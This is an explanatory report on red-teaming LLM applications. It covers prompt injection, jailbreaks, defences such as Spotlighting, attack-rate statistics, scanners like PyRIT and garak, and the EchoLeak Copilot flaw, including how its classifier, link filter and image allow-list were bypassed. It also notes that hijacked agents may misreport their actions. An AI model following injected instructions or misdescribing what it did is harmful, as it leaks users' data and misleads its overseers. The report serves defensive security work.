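# Security testing of applications built on language models: red-teaming, prompt injection and the incentives to invest

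## How attackers take over language model applications, and how tests measure it

A language model application, such as a chatbot, coding tool or email assistant, is a product that sends text to a large language model and uses the output. A large language model is a program trained to predict how a text continues. Many of these applications are now agents, in which the model chooses actions such as sending an email or running code. It takes these actions through tools, which are functions the developer lets it call.

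All applications built on language models are vulnerable to text written by strangers, which can change what the application does because the model reads it along with everything else. Security engineers use the term prompt injection for text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. To learn how exposed a product is, companies red-team it, meaning they attack it themselves or hire someone to do so. The results are usually percentages, and readers can easily think a low percentage means the product is safer than it is.

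### One request through an email assistant

Suppose an employee asks an email assistant to summarise this week's messages about an invoice. The application first assembles a prompt. It starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which describe the assistant's job and list its tools: search the mailbox, read a message, send a message. The employee's request comes next. The model then outputs a tool call, which is text in an agreed format, in this case requesting a mailbox search. The application recognises the format, runs the search, adds the messages it finds to the prompt and runs the model again. The model may then output the summary or another tool call.

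The stranger's text enters the model's input when the application adds the search results. Anyone who knows the employee's address can send a message to that mailbox. If the message contains instructions, such as to find a confidential document and forward it, the model may output tool calls that carry them out. The application will normally run these calls because they are in the right format and the employee has permission to read and send mail. The attacker doesn't need a password or access to the company's network.

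In a July 2025 account of its own defences, Microsoft describes how web pages, shared documents and the data that tools return are added to the user's prompt in the same way. A plain text file is enough to carry an injection, and an attacker can hide the instructions from human readers, for example as white text on a white background. Attackers can also get data out without sending an email. An application that displays images may fetch one from an address on the attacker's server that contains the stolen data, which delivers the data without any click from the user.

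Developers label each part of the prompt with a role tag that marks it as system, user or tool text, and model makers train their models to give tool output less authority. But the tags and the text they enclose still reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that it processes. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well the tags determine the role that a model internally assigns to text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained simple classifiers to recover the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. When applied to text whose style conflicted with its tag, the classifiers mostly gave the role that the style suggested, so the model represents text that sounds like a user's almost as if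 it came from the user.

This confusion predicted which attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that a contrary instruction typed into a text for translation could make OpenAI's GPT-3 model abandon the translation. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection". Willison (2022) pointed out in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that programmers were already building products by pasting a customer's text onto a fixed prompt. Within days, users were hijacking a recruitment startup's Twitter bot. These were direct prompt injections, in which the user attacks the developer's instructions.

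Indirect prompt injection reaches the model through content that the application reads, and the user is usually the victim. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. Instructions on a web page, hidden from the viewer, affected the assistant in the browser's sidebar. Greshake and colleagues also listed email as a delivery route, when email assistants had barely reached the market, and warned that an assistant that could read and send mail could spread an injection between mailboxes like a computer worm.

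A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to produce what its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections by who is harmed. Jailbreaks mostly concern content that is harmful to the public, while prompt injections harm particular users by leaking their data or deleting their files. The distinction matters for testing because a model that refuses every request for weapons instructions may still forward a user's mailbox to a stranger, as forwarding mail is a legitimate task for an email assistant. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that developers who confuse the two often dismiss prompt injection as something that embarrasses the model vendor but doesn't concern them.

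### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to a database. A poorly written program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a web form, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can read or delete the whole database. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats that text as part of the command.

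In his first post, Willison hoped for a similar arrangement for language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note to the first post saying he now thought separate inputs were "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to implement on the current architecture of language models.

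*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, makes the fullest version of the argument. Its author, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, explains that executing instructions and storing data are separate operations in a database, so engineers can enforce a boundary between them. A language model processes instructions and data in the same way, by predicting the next token. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve the application. Developers can train the model to favour the recruiter's instructions, mark the CV as data or scan it for attacks. He argues that these defences all try to impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, so prompt injection may never be fully preventable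 in the way that SQL injection is.

David C would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its privileges, so designers should limit what the model can do. He endorses the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to tools that the developer would not give the stranger. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

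His argument concerns current models and does not rule out building one with a real boundary. It also applies only to the model. The surrounding application can identify which text came from the mailbox and which from the employee, and ordinary software can act on that information even if the model does not. This leaves room for a partial equivalent of the parameterised query outside the model. The results of Ye and colleagues support the NCSC's pessimism about the model itself, because the labels failed even in models that had been trained to follow them.

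OWASP, a non-profit foundation whose lists of common software flaws many security teams use as a baseline, reached much the same position in August 2026 with its new Top 10 for language model applications. According to Respan (2026), a vendor of testing tools, the entry on prompt injection acknowledges that no clean equivalent of the parameterised query exists. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes OWASP's resulting advice to stop seeking a model that nobody can fool and to build the system so that "nothing important breaks" when someone fools the model. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs, a security company, that three years earlier prompt injection had seemed comparable to SQL injection and largely avoidable with care, but that this assumption had proved false. OpenAI has also said that the problem may never be fully solved.

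Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk in OWASP's ranking for the third time, and their vote carried three-quarters of the weight. The rest came from 6,639 classified incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* explains that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP thinks fewer clean cases reach public databases because teams work hard to prevent injection. That is plausible, but the counts cannot confirm it, because they would look the same if few attackers had tried it yet.

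### The lethal trifecta

If an attacker can sometimes steer the model, the damage depends on what the application can reach. Willison offers a quick check, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". He warns that an agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The email assistant has all three, and so did Microsoft 365 Copilot when researchers found the EchoLeak flaw. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) attributes the flaw to this combination.

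A designer can do this check from the list of tools, without estimating how often the model will follow a malicious instruction. When researchers report such flaws, vendors usually close the route by which data leaves. They keep the other two properties because an email assistant needs private data and incoming mail to be useful. This works less well when users combine tools from different suppliers, because each tool may be harmless alone and no single vendor is responsible for the combination.

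Meta has turned the idea into a "rule of two", which says that an agent should have no more than two of the three properties in any session unless a human approves. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher and OWASP contributor, called both ideas helpful heuristics but not complete defences, and said that researchers had already shown attacks with only two of the properties present. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports his remarks but does not name the attacks. Some gap is to be expected because the trifecta describes theft, and an assistant that cannot send anything out can still delete messages or give its user a false summary. It is also hard to identify every route by which information can leave. Microsoft notes that if an attacker can observe whether the application called a certain tool, the call itself can leak a single bit.

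### Defences that lower the odds and defences that block

Microsoft divides its defences into probabilistic and deterministic ones. A probabilistic defence makes an attack less likely to succeed but cannot rule it out. Microsoft's examples include Spotlighting, which marks or re-encodes outside text to help the model distinguish it from the user's instructions, and Prompt Shields, a classifier that scans incoming text for signs of an attack. A deterministic defence is a rule that ordinary software enforces whatever the model outputs. For example, if an application never loads images from unapproved addresses, no wording in an email can make it send data to such an address by loading an image.

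A deterministic defence guarantees only what its rule covers. Fogel described attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker, because the agent could carry out the attack using only commands on the list. Human approval has a similar limit. In Microsoft's Outlook, Copilot can draft an email but the user has to send it, so the protection depends on how carefully the user reads the draft. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where it can build them and uses probabilistic ones elsewhere, such as for detecting injections, where it knows of no deterministic method.

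### What an attack success rate measures

Testers usually report an attack success rate, and its meaning depends on what they divide by. If they make 100 attempts at each of ten scenarios and 20 attempts succeed, all in the same two scenarios, the rate is 2% of attempts but 20% of scenarios. The 2% figure is the chance that a single random attempt succeeds, while the 20% figure shows how much of the product a persistent attacker could break.

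Testers also have to define a successful attack. Ye and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the agent uploaded a secret file to an outside server, which software can check. Deciding whether a jailbroken answer is harmful takes judgement, and testers often leave it to another language model. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that such models judge less well than humans and that an attack may fool the judge as well as the target. They add that a defence can score perfectly by refusing every request. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the application still completes with the defence in place.

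The choice of attacks matters most. A static test uses a list of attacks fixed beforehand, while in an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the attack in response to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, to try both kinds of attack against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The success rate was as low as 1% with the benchmark's static attacks, but exceeded 95% for both defences with an automated search that kept adjusting its attacks.

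Even an accurate low success rate can mislead, because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, that is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. Some security products claim to catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade by the standards of web security. If the remaining 5% get through and work, then by the same formula an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts.

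When no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)^n, and setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the bound. After 100 such trials, a rate of 3% is still compatible with the result.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 10 attempts | Chance in 100 attempts | Clean trials needed to rule the rate out at 95% confidence |
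|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | about 60 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | about 3,000 |

Under these formulas, a tester who wants to claim that 100 attempts have at most a 1% chance of producing a success would have to show that p is below roughly 0.01%. That takes about 30,000 trials without a success.

Both calculations assume that p stays constant and that attempts are independent, but real attacks violate these assumptions. An attacker who learns from failures raises p, as the automated search of Nasr and colleagues did, and the first formula understates the danger. It overstates the danger when attempts tend to fail together. If an attack always works on one installation in 100 and never on the others, the average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts against a single installation chosen at random still have only a 1% chance of success. Defenders can also reduce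 k. David C advises logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack, and the early failures may reveal it.

The 3/n bound also requires that the trials resemble the attacks the product will face and that the tester notice every success. A tester learns far less from 300 rewordings of one attack than from 300 different attacks. A clean static test gives a bound only for attacks like those on its list, and an attacker who adapts can succeed far more often, as the jump from 1% to over 95% shows. The bound also applies only to the version tested. Rando and colleagues point out that vendors often update their models without announcing it, in which case the count of clean trials should restart from zero.

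## How a red team examines a product: Microsoft's review of 100 products

A success rate depends on which attacks the testers try and which outcomes they look for. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI products, makes these choices. The paper draws on more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024, which covered over 100 products. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots, Microsoft's word for its AI assistants. In about three-quarters of the products, then, the model was one of several components.

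The red team looks for problems and leaves the product teams to fix them. The paper doesn't report how many flaws the team found or how many Microsoft fixed. It is good evidence of how the team works and what kinds of flaws turn up, but not of how secure the products were.

### How the team describes a threat

Bullwinkel and colleagues break every threat into five parts: the system (the product under test), the actor (the person the testers imitate), the techniques (that person's methods), the weakness (the flaw that lets those methods work) and the impact (the resulting harm). In their example, a scammer (the actor) emails hidden instructions to someone whose assistant (the system) summarises mail. The technique is indirect prompt injection. The weakness is that the model struggles to distinguish its developer's instructions from the text of a message, so its summary includes a malicious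 link. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware if the user clicks it.

The actor does not have to be hostile. In some operations, the testers played users in distress, such as someone who had lost a relative, to see whether a chatbot's replies could cause harm.

The team starts with the worst results a product could cause, given what it can do and where people will use it, then works out how someone could bring them about. The same model needs closer testing when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. The choice of tests also depends on the model's capabilities. A small model that cannot decode an encoded message cannot follow instructions hidden in one, so testing it for that attack wastes time. A larger model may be more exposed because it can interpret more of what an attacker sends.

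### Simple attacks and an outdated video library

Academic researchers often search for attacks with gradient-based methods, which use a model's internal parameters to calculate how to change an input so that the model produces a chosen output. They take a lot of computing power and usually require full access to the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple techniques often work just as well, and recommend trying those first because real attackers will.

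In one case study, the team tested a model that accepts both images and text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the testers put the instructions inside an image. The team attributes this to insufficient safety training. Testing only typed requests would have made the model seem much safer than it was.

Another product was a video-processing application that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common open-source program for handling video. That version had a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an attacker make a server send requests for them. An attacker could have uploaded a crafted video file to reach the company's internal resources and gain higher privileges. Training the model to resist prompt injection would not have fixed the flaw, because it was in FFmpeg. The product team updated FFmpeg and moved it into an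 isolated environment without network access.

Other attacks combined several weaknesses. In one operation, the testers used prompt injection to learn which internal functions an application had. They then used an indirect injection to make the application write code that called those functions. When the code ran, it exfiltrated private user data. Finding all three steps required both model testing, for the two injections, and conventional security testing, for the code execution.

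Bullwinkel and colleagues also distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking. A benchmark uses the same questions to compare many models, but it covers only harms that somebody has already defined. Red-teaming takes more human effort but can find new harms. They don't expect the work ever to finish. They aim to use repeated rounds of attack and repair to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it.

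### What has changed since the paper

Agents have since become the team's main concern. In April 2025 it published a list of ways agents can fail, based largely on interviews and forecasts. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) revises the list after 12 months of attacks on working agents and adds seven categories. They include malicious instructions in the descriptions of third-party tools, and text planted early in a session that biases later steps.

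The testers exploited weaknesses in human approval more consistently than any others. They wore users down with repeated requests, took advantage of systems in which the model decided when to ask for approval, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. In several engagements, an outside input led to serious results, such as exfiltration, with no human action after the user had started the agent. Microsoft reports frequencies only in words such as "very high", so readers can tell which weaknesses to test for but not how common each is. Microsoft recommends that ordinary software decide when to ask for approval and build the request from the actual tool calls, because an agent under an attacker's influence may describe its own action misleadingly.

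The testers also found that many of their most damaging attacks depended on learning an agent's tools or internal structure, often just by asking the agent. Such a leak is mostly embarrassing in a plain chatbot, but an attacker can use it to work out which of an agent's functions are worth targeting.

The other change is that product engineers do some of the testing themselves, and start earlier. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) presents two free tools for them. RAMPART turns a red team's findings into automatic tests that run whenever engineers change the product. Clarity gives a team questions about its design before anyone writes code. Microsoft says the most expensive failures usually begin with an early decision that nobody challenged, such as giving an agent access to a tool without thinking through the risks. By the time a red team finds the problem, engineers have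 built most of the product.

### From an inventory to the first attacks

A product team can begin by listing everything the application can read and everything it can do. For an email assistant, the inputs include messages, attachments, calendar invitations and the descriptions of its tools. The actions include every way it can send, delete or display something. Microsoft also recommends recording outside plugins and tool descriptions and keeping their versions fixed, because a supplier can change an agent's behaviour by rewording a description.

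OWASP's guidance is most useful at this stage, as a check on coverage. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* advises organisations to list every AI system they run, rank each by its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and its potential impact, and name someone responsible for its risks. It then recommends applying the Top 10 to every system built on a language model. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides testing into the model, the implementation around it, the infrastructure and the behaviour of the running system. The FFmpeg flaw is in the infrastructure, which a team that tests only prompts never examines. For agents, OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* adds threats such as unauthorised tool calls and persistent memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information that the agent stores and uses later.

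Next the team decides which outcomes count as harm. "Leaks data" is too vague to test, but software can check the outbox for text from a confidential message sent to an address outside the company. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), added specific outcomes like this to the AgentDojo benchmark. They included running a program from an unknown address, sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing a phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that its testers could frequently bring about all three.

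People should make the first attacks by hand, because ready-made attacks can make a product look safer than it is. CAISI tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the testers had not used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the product.

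In a later competition, more than 400 participants attempted over 250,000 attacks on agents running on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, while the reverse did not hold. A team collecting attacks for its own tests should therefore prefer those that have beaten strong models.

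### What PyRIT and garak automate

Manual testing cannot cover every combination of attack, language and entry point, so teams automate the repetitive part. PyRIT, which Microsoft's red team built and released as open source, can hold a conversation with its target. One language model writes an attack, the target replies, and another model judges the reply. The attacking model then adjusts its next message, and the exchange repeats until the attack succeeds or reaches a limit. Other components translate, reword or encode the text. Microsoft's *PyRIT* describes a command-line scanner, a graphical interface and connections to complete applications through a web browser. Microsoft also builds PyRIT into its AI Red Teaming Agent, a service that customers can use to test their own models and agents (Microsoft, 2025).

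PyRIT's main weakness in testing agents is that it checks what they write rather than what they do. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) found that PyRIT handled conversations well but could not by itself observe real tool calls or an agent's internal state, or test several agents working together. If an assistant writes that it has refused a request but sends the email anyway, a judge that reads only the reply will record a safe result. RAMPART, which uses PyRIT's attacks, partly fixes this by checking which tools the agent called and what happened. The paper also concludes that PyRIT needs an expert to choose the goals and interpret the findings.

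The chipmaker NVIDIA maintains garak, a free scanner that works more like a checklist. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists over 190 probes, each sending prompts meant to cause one kind of failure. Detectors then check the replies, often by looking for keywords. The probes are tagged with categories from OWASP's Top 10, so a team can run every probe for prompt injection with one command. By default, garak collects five replies to each prompt, which can easily miss a rare failure. If a prompt works one time in ten and the attempts are independent, five replies will include no successes 59% of the time.

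garak's *FAQ* answers "No" to whether the results are scientifically valid, and warns against comparing the scores of different probes. garak's *Calibration* offers a partial remedy by comparing a model's score with those of a set of current models. This shows whether the model does worse than its peers, but all of them may be too weak for the job.

The detectors are also a source of error. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compared four scanners' verdicts on over a thousand replies with labels assigned by hand. In the worst case, garak's error rate in detecting successful attacks was 37%. PyRIT, which uses language models as judges, was the most reliable.

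In *When Scanners Lie*, a later study of garak by some of the same researchers, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) kept the attacks and replies fixed but replaced garak's own detectors with a language model as judge. The detectors and the model disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. Replacing the weaker detectors raised accuracy from 72% to 89%, measured against a different model's verdicts, so about one verdict in nine was still wrong by that measure. They tested version 0.13.2, and garak has since reached 0.18.0 and begun to publish error measures for its detectors. A simpler test for an email assistant is to check whether it sent the forbidden message.

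Newer tools also automate the choice of attack. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an agent that selects from over 45 attack strategies and shortens a full assessment from weeks to days. The paper does not formally compare the agent's choices with an expert's, and it acknowledges that no fixed catalogue can be complete. Attackers trained to adapt to a particular defence go further than PyRIT or garak.

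### Ranking, fixing, re-testing and monitoring

Automated testing produces more findings than a team can fix at once, and an average success rate is a poor guide to which to fix first. CAISI measured five outcomes, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, which doesn't show that running a malicious program was both among the easier outcomes to achieve and among the most damaging. That failure should be fixed before a more frequent but harmless one, and a rare theft of files may also deserve priority over the harmless one.

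Retries change the ranking again. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, each attack would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. The rate reached only 80% because some attacks kept failing while others needed only a few tries, and a team can learn which are which only by repeating them.

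The best fix removes the route to the harm, as isolating FFmpeg did. Blocking only the wording of one reported attack leaves the weakness open to attacks worded differently. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* advises designers to assume that some injections will succeed, to combine probabilistic and deterministic defences, and to give agents only the permissions they need, for only as long as they need them. Copilot's defences follow the same approach. According to the guidance, the extra layers also slow the product down, take engineers' time and sometimes block legitimate actions.

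After a fix, the team repeats the original attack with variations, then reruns the rest of its tests, because a fix can create a new weakness. It should do the same whenever the model, the system prompt or a tool changes. RAMPART automates this retesting and lets engineers set a threshold, such as safe behaviour in at least 80% of runs. Microsoft gives 80% as an example, but it would be far too lenient for data theft, because an attack that works in 20% of independent attempts has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten.

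Monitoring can catch attacks that testing missed. Microsoft suggests checking whether an agent has drifted from the task the user gave it, and blocking risky sequences of tool calls. The sequence matters because each step of a gradual attack may look normal. Microsoft's red team found that detecting such attacks required analysing the whole session, and that most of the systems it tested could not do this.

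### A test plan for an email assistant

Take an assistant that reads mail, attachments and calendar invitations, sends and deletes messages, and displays images. Its developers have added a rule in ordinary software that nothing may leave for an outside address without the user's approval. Their plan might look like this:

| Asset | Entry point | Forbidden outcome | Number of trials | Pass criterion |
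|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential messages | Incoming email | The model requests a tool call that would send their content outside the company | 300 different attacks | No successes |
| Confidential messages | Any output of the model | A message or image request leaves for an outside address without approval | Every route by which data can leave, once per change | The software blocks every request |
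| The user's authority | Attached document | The assistant sends a colleague a message that the user did not ask for | 300 different attacks | No successes |
| The mailbox | Calendar invitation | The assistant deletes messages | 300 different attacks | No successes |
| Accurate summaries | Incoming email | A summary presents an attacker's payment details as genuine | 100 different attacks | At most one success |
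| Usefulness | Ordinary mail without an attack | The assistant fails a legitimate request | 200 tasks | At least 190 completed |

If an attack fails in all 300 trials, its true success rate is below about 1% per attempt with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule. If it succeeds once in 100 trials, the upper limit is about 4.7% at the same confidence. The team accepts the higher limit for summaries because a user may still notice false payment details before paying.

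A 1% rate is still too high for confidential mail, since an attacker can send many emails. The same asset therefore appears in two rows. The first measures how often attacks on the model succeed, and the second tests the rule that should block the forbidden action when they do. Engineers can test the rule by replacing the model with a dummy that always requests that action. The rule either blocks the request or has a bug, so this test needs no statistics.

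Because of the last row, the team can't pass its own test with an assistant that refuses everything. Once developers have fixed the product against these 1,000 attacks, rerunning them is useful for catching old faults that return, but it gives only weak evidence of how the product will handle new attacks, so people have to write new ones.

### The objection that red-teaming has no common standard

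A company can announce that it hired a red team without revealing what the team tried, so outsiders cannot tell whether the examination was serious. Even honest exercises are hard to compare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that results vary with the team's members and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. It adds that finding nothing does not show that the risk is low, particularly if the team had little access or time. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside companies, describes unclear procedures and limited collaboration between testers, subject experts and users.

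*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that AI red-teaming has become too narrowly technical and has lost touch with established cybersecurity. Red-teaming began in military war games as a way to challenge the assumptions behind a plan, including whether to go ahead with it. A team brought in just before launch can report bugs but can hardly question whether the product should exist in that form. Microsoft's own remarks about late discoveries support this criticism, and Clarity is an attempt to address it. The FFmpeg case, however, shows that at least one AI red team still looks for conventional security flaws.

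Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that organisations need clearer ways to communicate their methods and findings. They offer their five-part description of threats as a step towards that, but warn that individual frameworks are often too restrictive. Testers who follow a fixed procedure are less likely to find what its designers did not foresee. The UK regulator Ofcom also found no single formula for red teaming, and its *Red teaming for Gen AI harms* recommends ten good practices instead.

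Standards bodies have started to respond. OWASP has published criteria for judging companies that sell red-teaming and plans a standard methodology. In January 2026, NIST was still asking industry how to assess and test agents (CDO Magazine, *NIST Seeks Industry Input on Securing AI Agent Development and Deployment*, 2026). Wallsten and Oh Lam counted over 80 substantive replies (*Securing AI Agent Systems*, 2026). NIST then released a draft vocabulary of attacks and defences (Hamin, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2026), which is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). Testers can use it to describe their findings in common terms, and later standards can build on it, but it does not specify how many attacks to try or what result to accept.

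The lack of a standard is a much bigger problem when testers report no flaws than when they report one. If they show that an email made an assistant send out a confidential file, the finding is valid whatever procedure they followed. But readers can conclude little from a report of no flaws unless the testers also publish which version they tested, which entry points they used, how many attacks they tried and of what kinds, and how they decided whether an attack had succeeded.

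## The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let a stranger steal a company's data by sending one email to one employee. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Copilot had several defences against such attacks, and EchoLeak got past each of them. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but in December 2026 researchers were still finding ways to make its assistants leak data.

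### What Copilot could read

Copilot can read whatever the employee using it can open, including emails, chats and shared files. That is too much to fit into one prompt, so when the employee asks a question, the application searches for passages that seem relevant and adds only those to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An email from outside the company can therefore end up in the same prompt as an internal strategy document.

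*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public reports, describes an attack by an outsider who had no account at the company and could not put questions to Copilot. The attacker could only email an employee and wait for that employee to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the email. If the search also found confidential files, the model received the attacker's instructions and the data together.

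"Zero-click" means that the victim does nothing with the email, though the attack worked only if the victim used Copilot. According to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), Aim demonstrated that internal memos, strategic documents and personal identifiers could leak without any visible sign to the user or the company's administrators.

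### How three safeguards failed

The attack got past three safeguards. A classifier scanned incoming text for prompt injections but missed the email, which read like ordinary business correspondence. A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise every way of writing a link. The browser would load images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that fetches content from other addresses on request. The browser contacted this service, which sent the stolen data to the attacker's server as part of the address it requested.

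The classifier was the only probabilistic defence. The link filter and the list of approved sites were deterministic and worked as written, but the filter covered too few kinds of link, and the list included a site that could forward requests to any other site.

Layers like these can be less safe than they look. If an attacker sends attacks at random, and three safeguards each miss one in ten independently, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. An attacker who studies the product can instead work on each safeguard separately, use partial successes to judge their progress, and then combine the solutions. In EchoLeak, an attack that beat only the classifier and the link filter would already have leaked data if the employee had clicked a link.

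### Disclosure, severity and the lack of known victims

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral's timeline dates the first repairs to April and the full fix, made on Microsoft's servers, to May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* also dates the final patch to May. Some accounts date the fix to June, probably because Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June and then added the flaw to that month's list of security fixes, as The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports. Customers had nothing to install, but they had no public warning during the roughly four months between Aim's report and the fix.

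The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. Aim gave it a CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page that tracks the flaw, lists scores of both 9.3 and 7.5. The lower score is based on an attack that is easy, requires no account and no action by the victim, and causes a high loss of confidentiality. It is also based on the assumption that the damage stays within the vulnerable component, which is questionable for an assistant that collects data from mail, chats and files. Changing that assumption alone raises the score to 8.6.

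Microsoft said it found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. The company was well placed to search for such evidence because the stolen data would have passed through one of its own services, but outsiders cannot check how thoroughly it searched.

The only known EchoLeak attack was a demonstration by Aim's own researchers, so Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling it the first known case in which someone weaponised prompt injection to steal data from a production system. The basic method was also familiar. Willison described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Aim added a complete route through Copilot's defences that required no click from the user. Over 10,000 businesses were using Copilot by mid-2024.

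### Microsoft's layers

Microsoft's July 2025 account of its defences, published a month after EchoLeak was disclosed, doesn't name the flaw. But comparing the account with the attack shows which layers of defence the attack got through and which it never reached.

Some layers are meant to stop the model from following instructions in outside text. Developers write system prompts that make injection harder, and Spotlighting marks the outside text in one of three ways. In delimiting mode, the application puts a randomised marker before and after the text. In datamarking mode, it inserts a special character throughout the text, for example between all the words. In encoding mode, it encodes the text in a scheme such as base64, which the model can decode but looks nothing like the user's request. In each mode, the system prompt tells the model not to obey instructions in the marked text.

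Hines and colleagues (2024) reported in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* that Spotlighting cut the share of successful attacks on GPT models of the time from over 50% to below 2%, with little effect on how well the models did the user's task. Adaptive attacks have since beaten Spotlighting so easily that the result is now mainly of historical interest. Of Spotlighting's modes, encoding separates outside text most clearly from the user's request, but a model that makes mistakes in decoding will also make mistakes in its summary.

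The public accounts of EchoLeak do not establish whether Copilot applied Spotlighting to incoming email at the time. Either way, the model followed the email's instructions, so this group of layers failed.

Microsoft trains the Prompt Shields classifier on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. When it flags a text, the application has to block the text or take another defensive action, and the company's security team can see the alert alongside other alerts. EchoLeak got past a classifier of this kind. Email is hard to classify because colleagues and customers constantly send legitimate requests to find documents or pass on information. A classifier strict enough to catch every malicious request would probably block many legitimate ones too.

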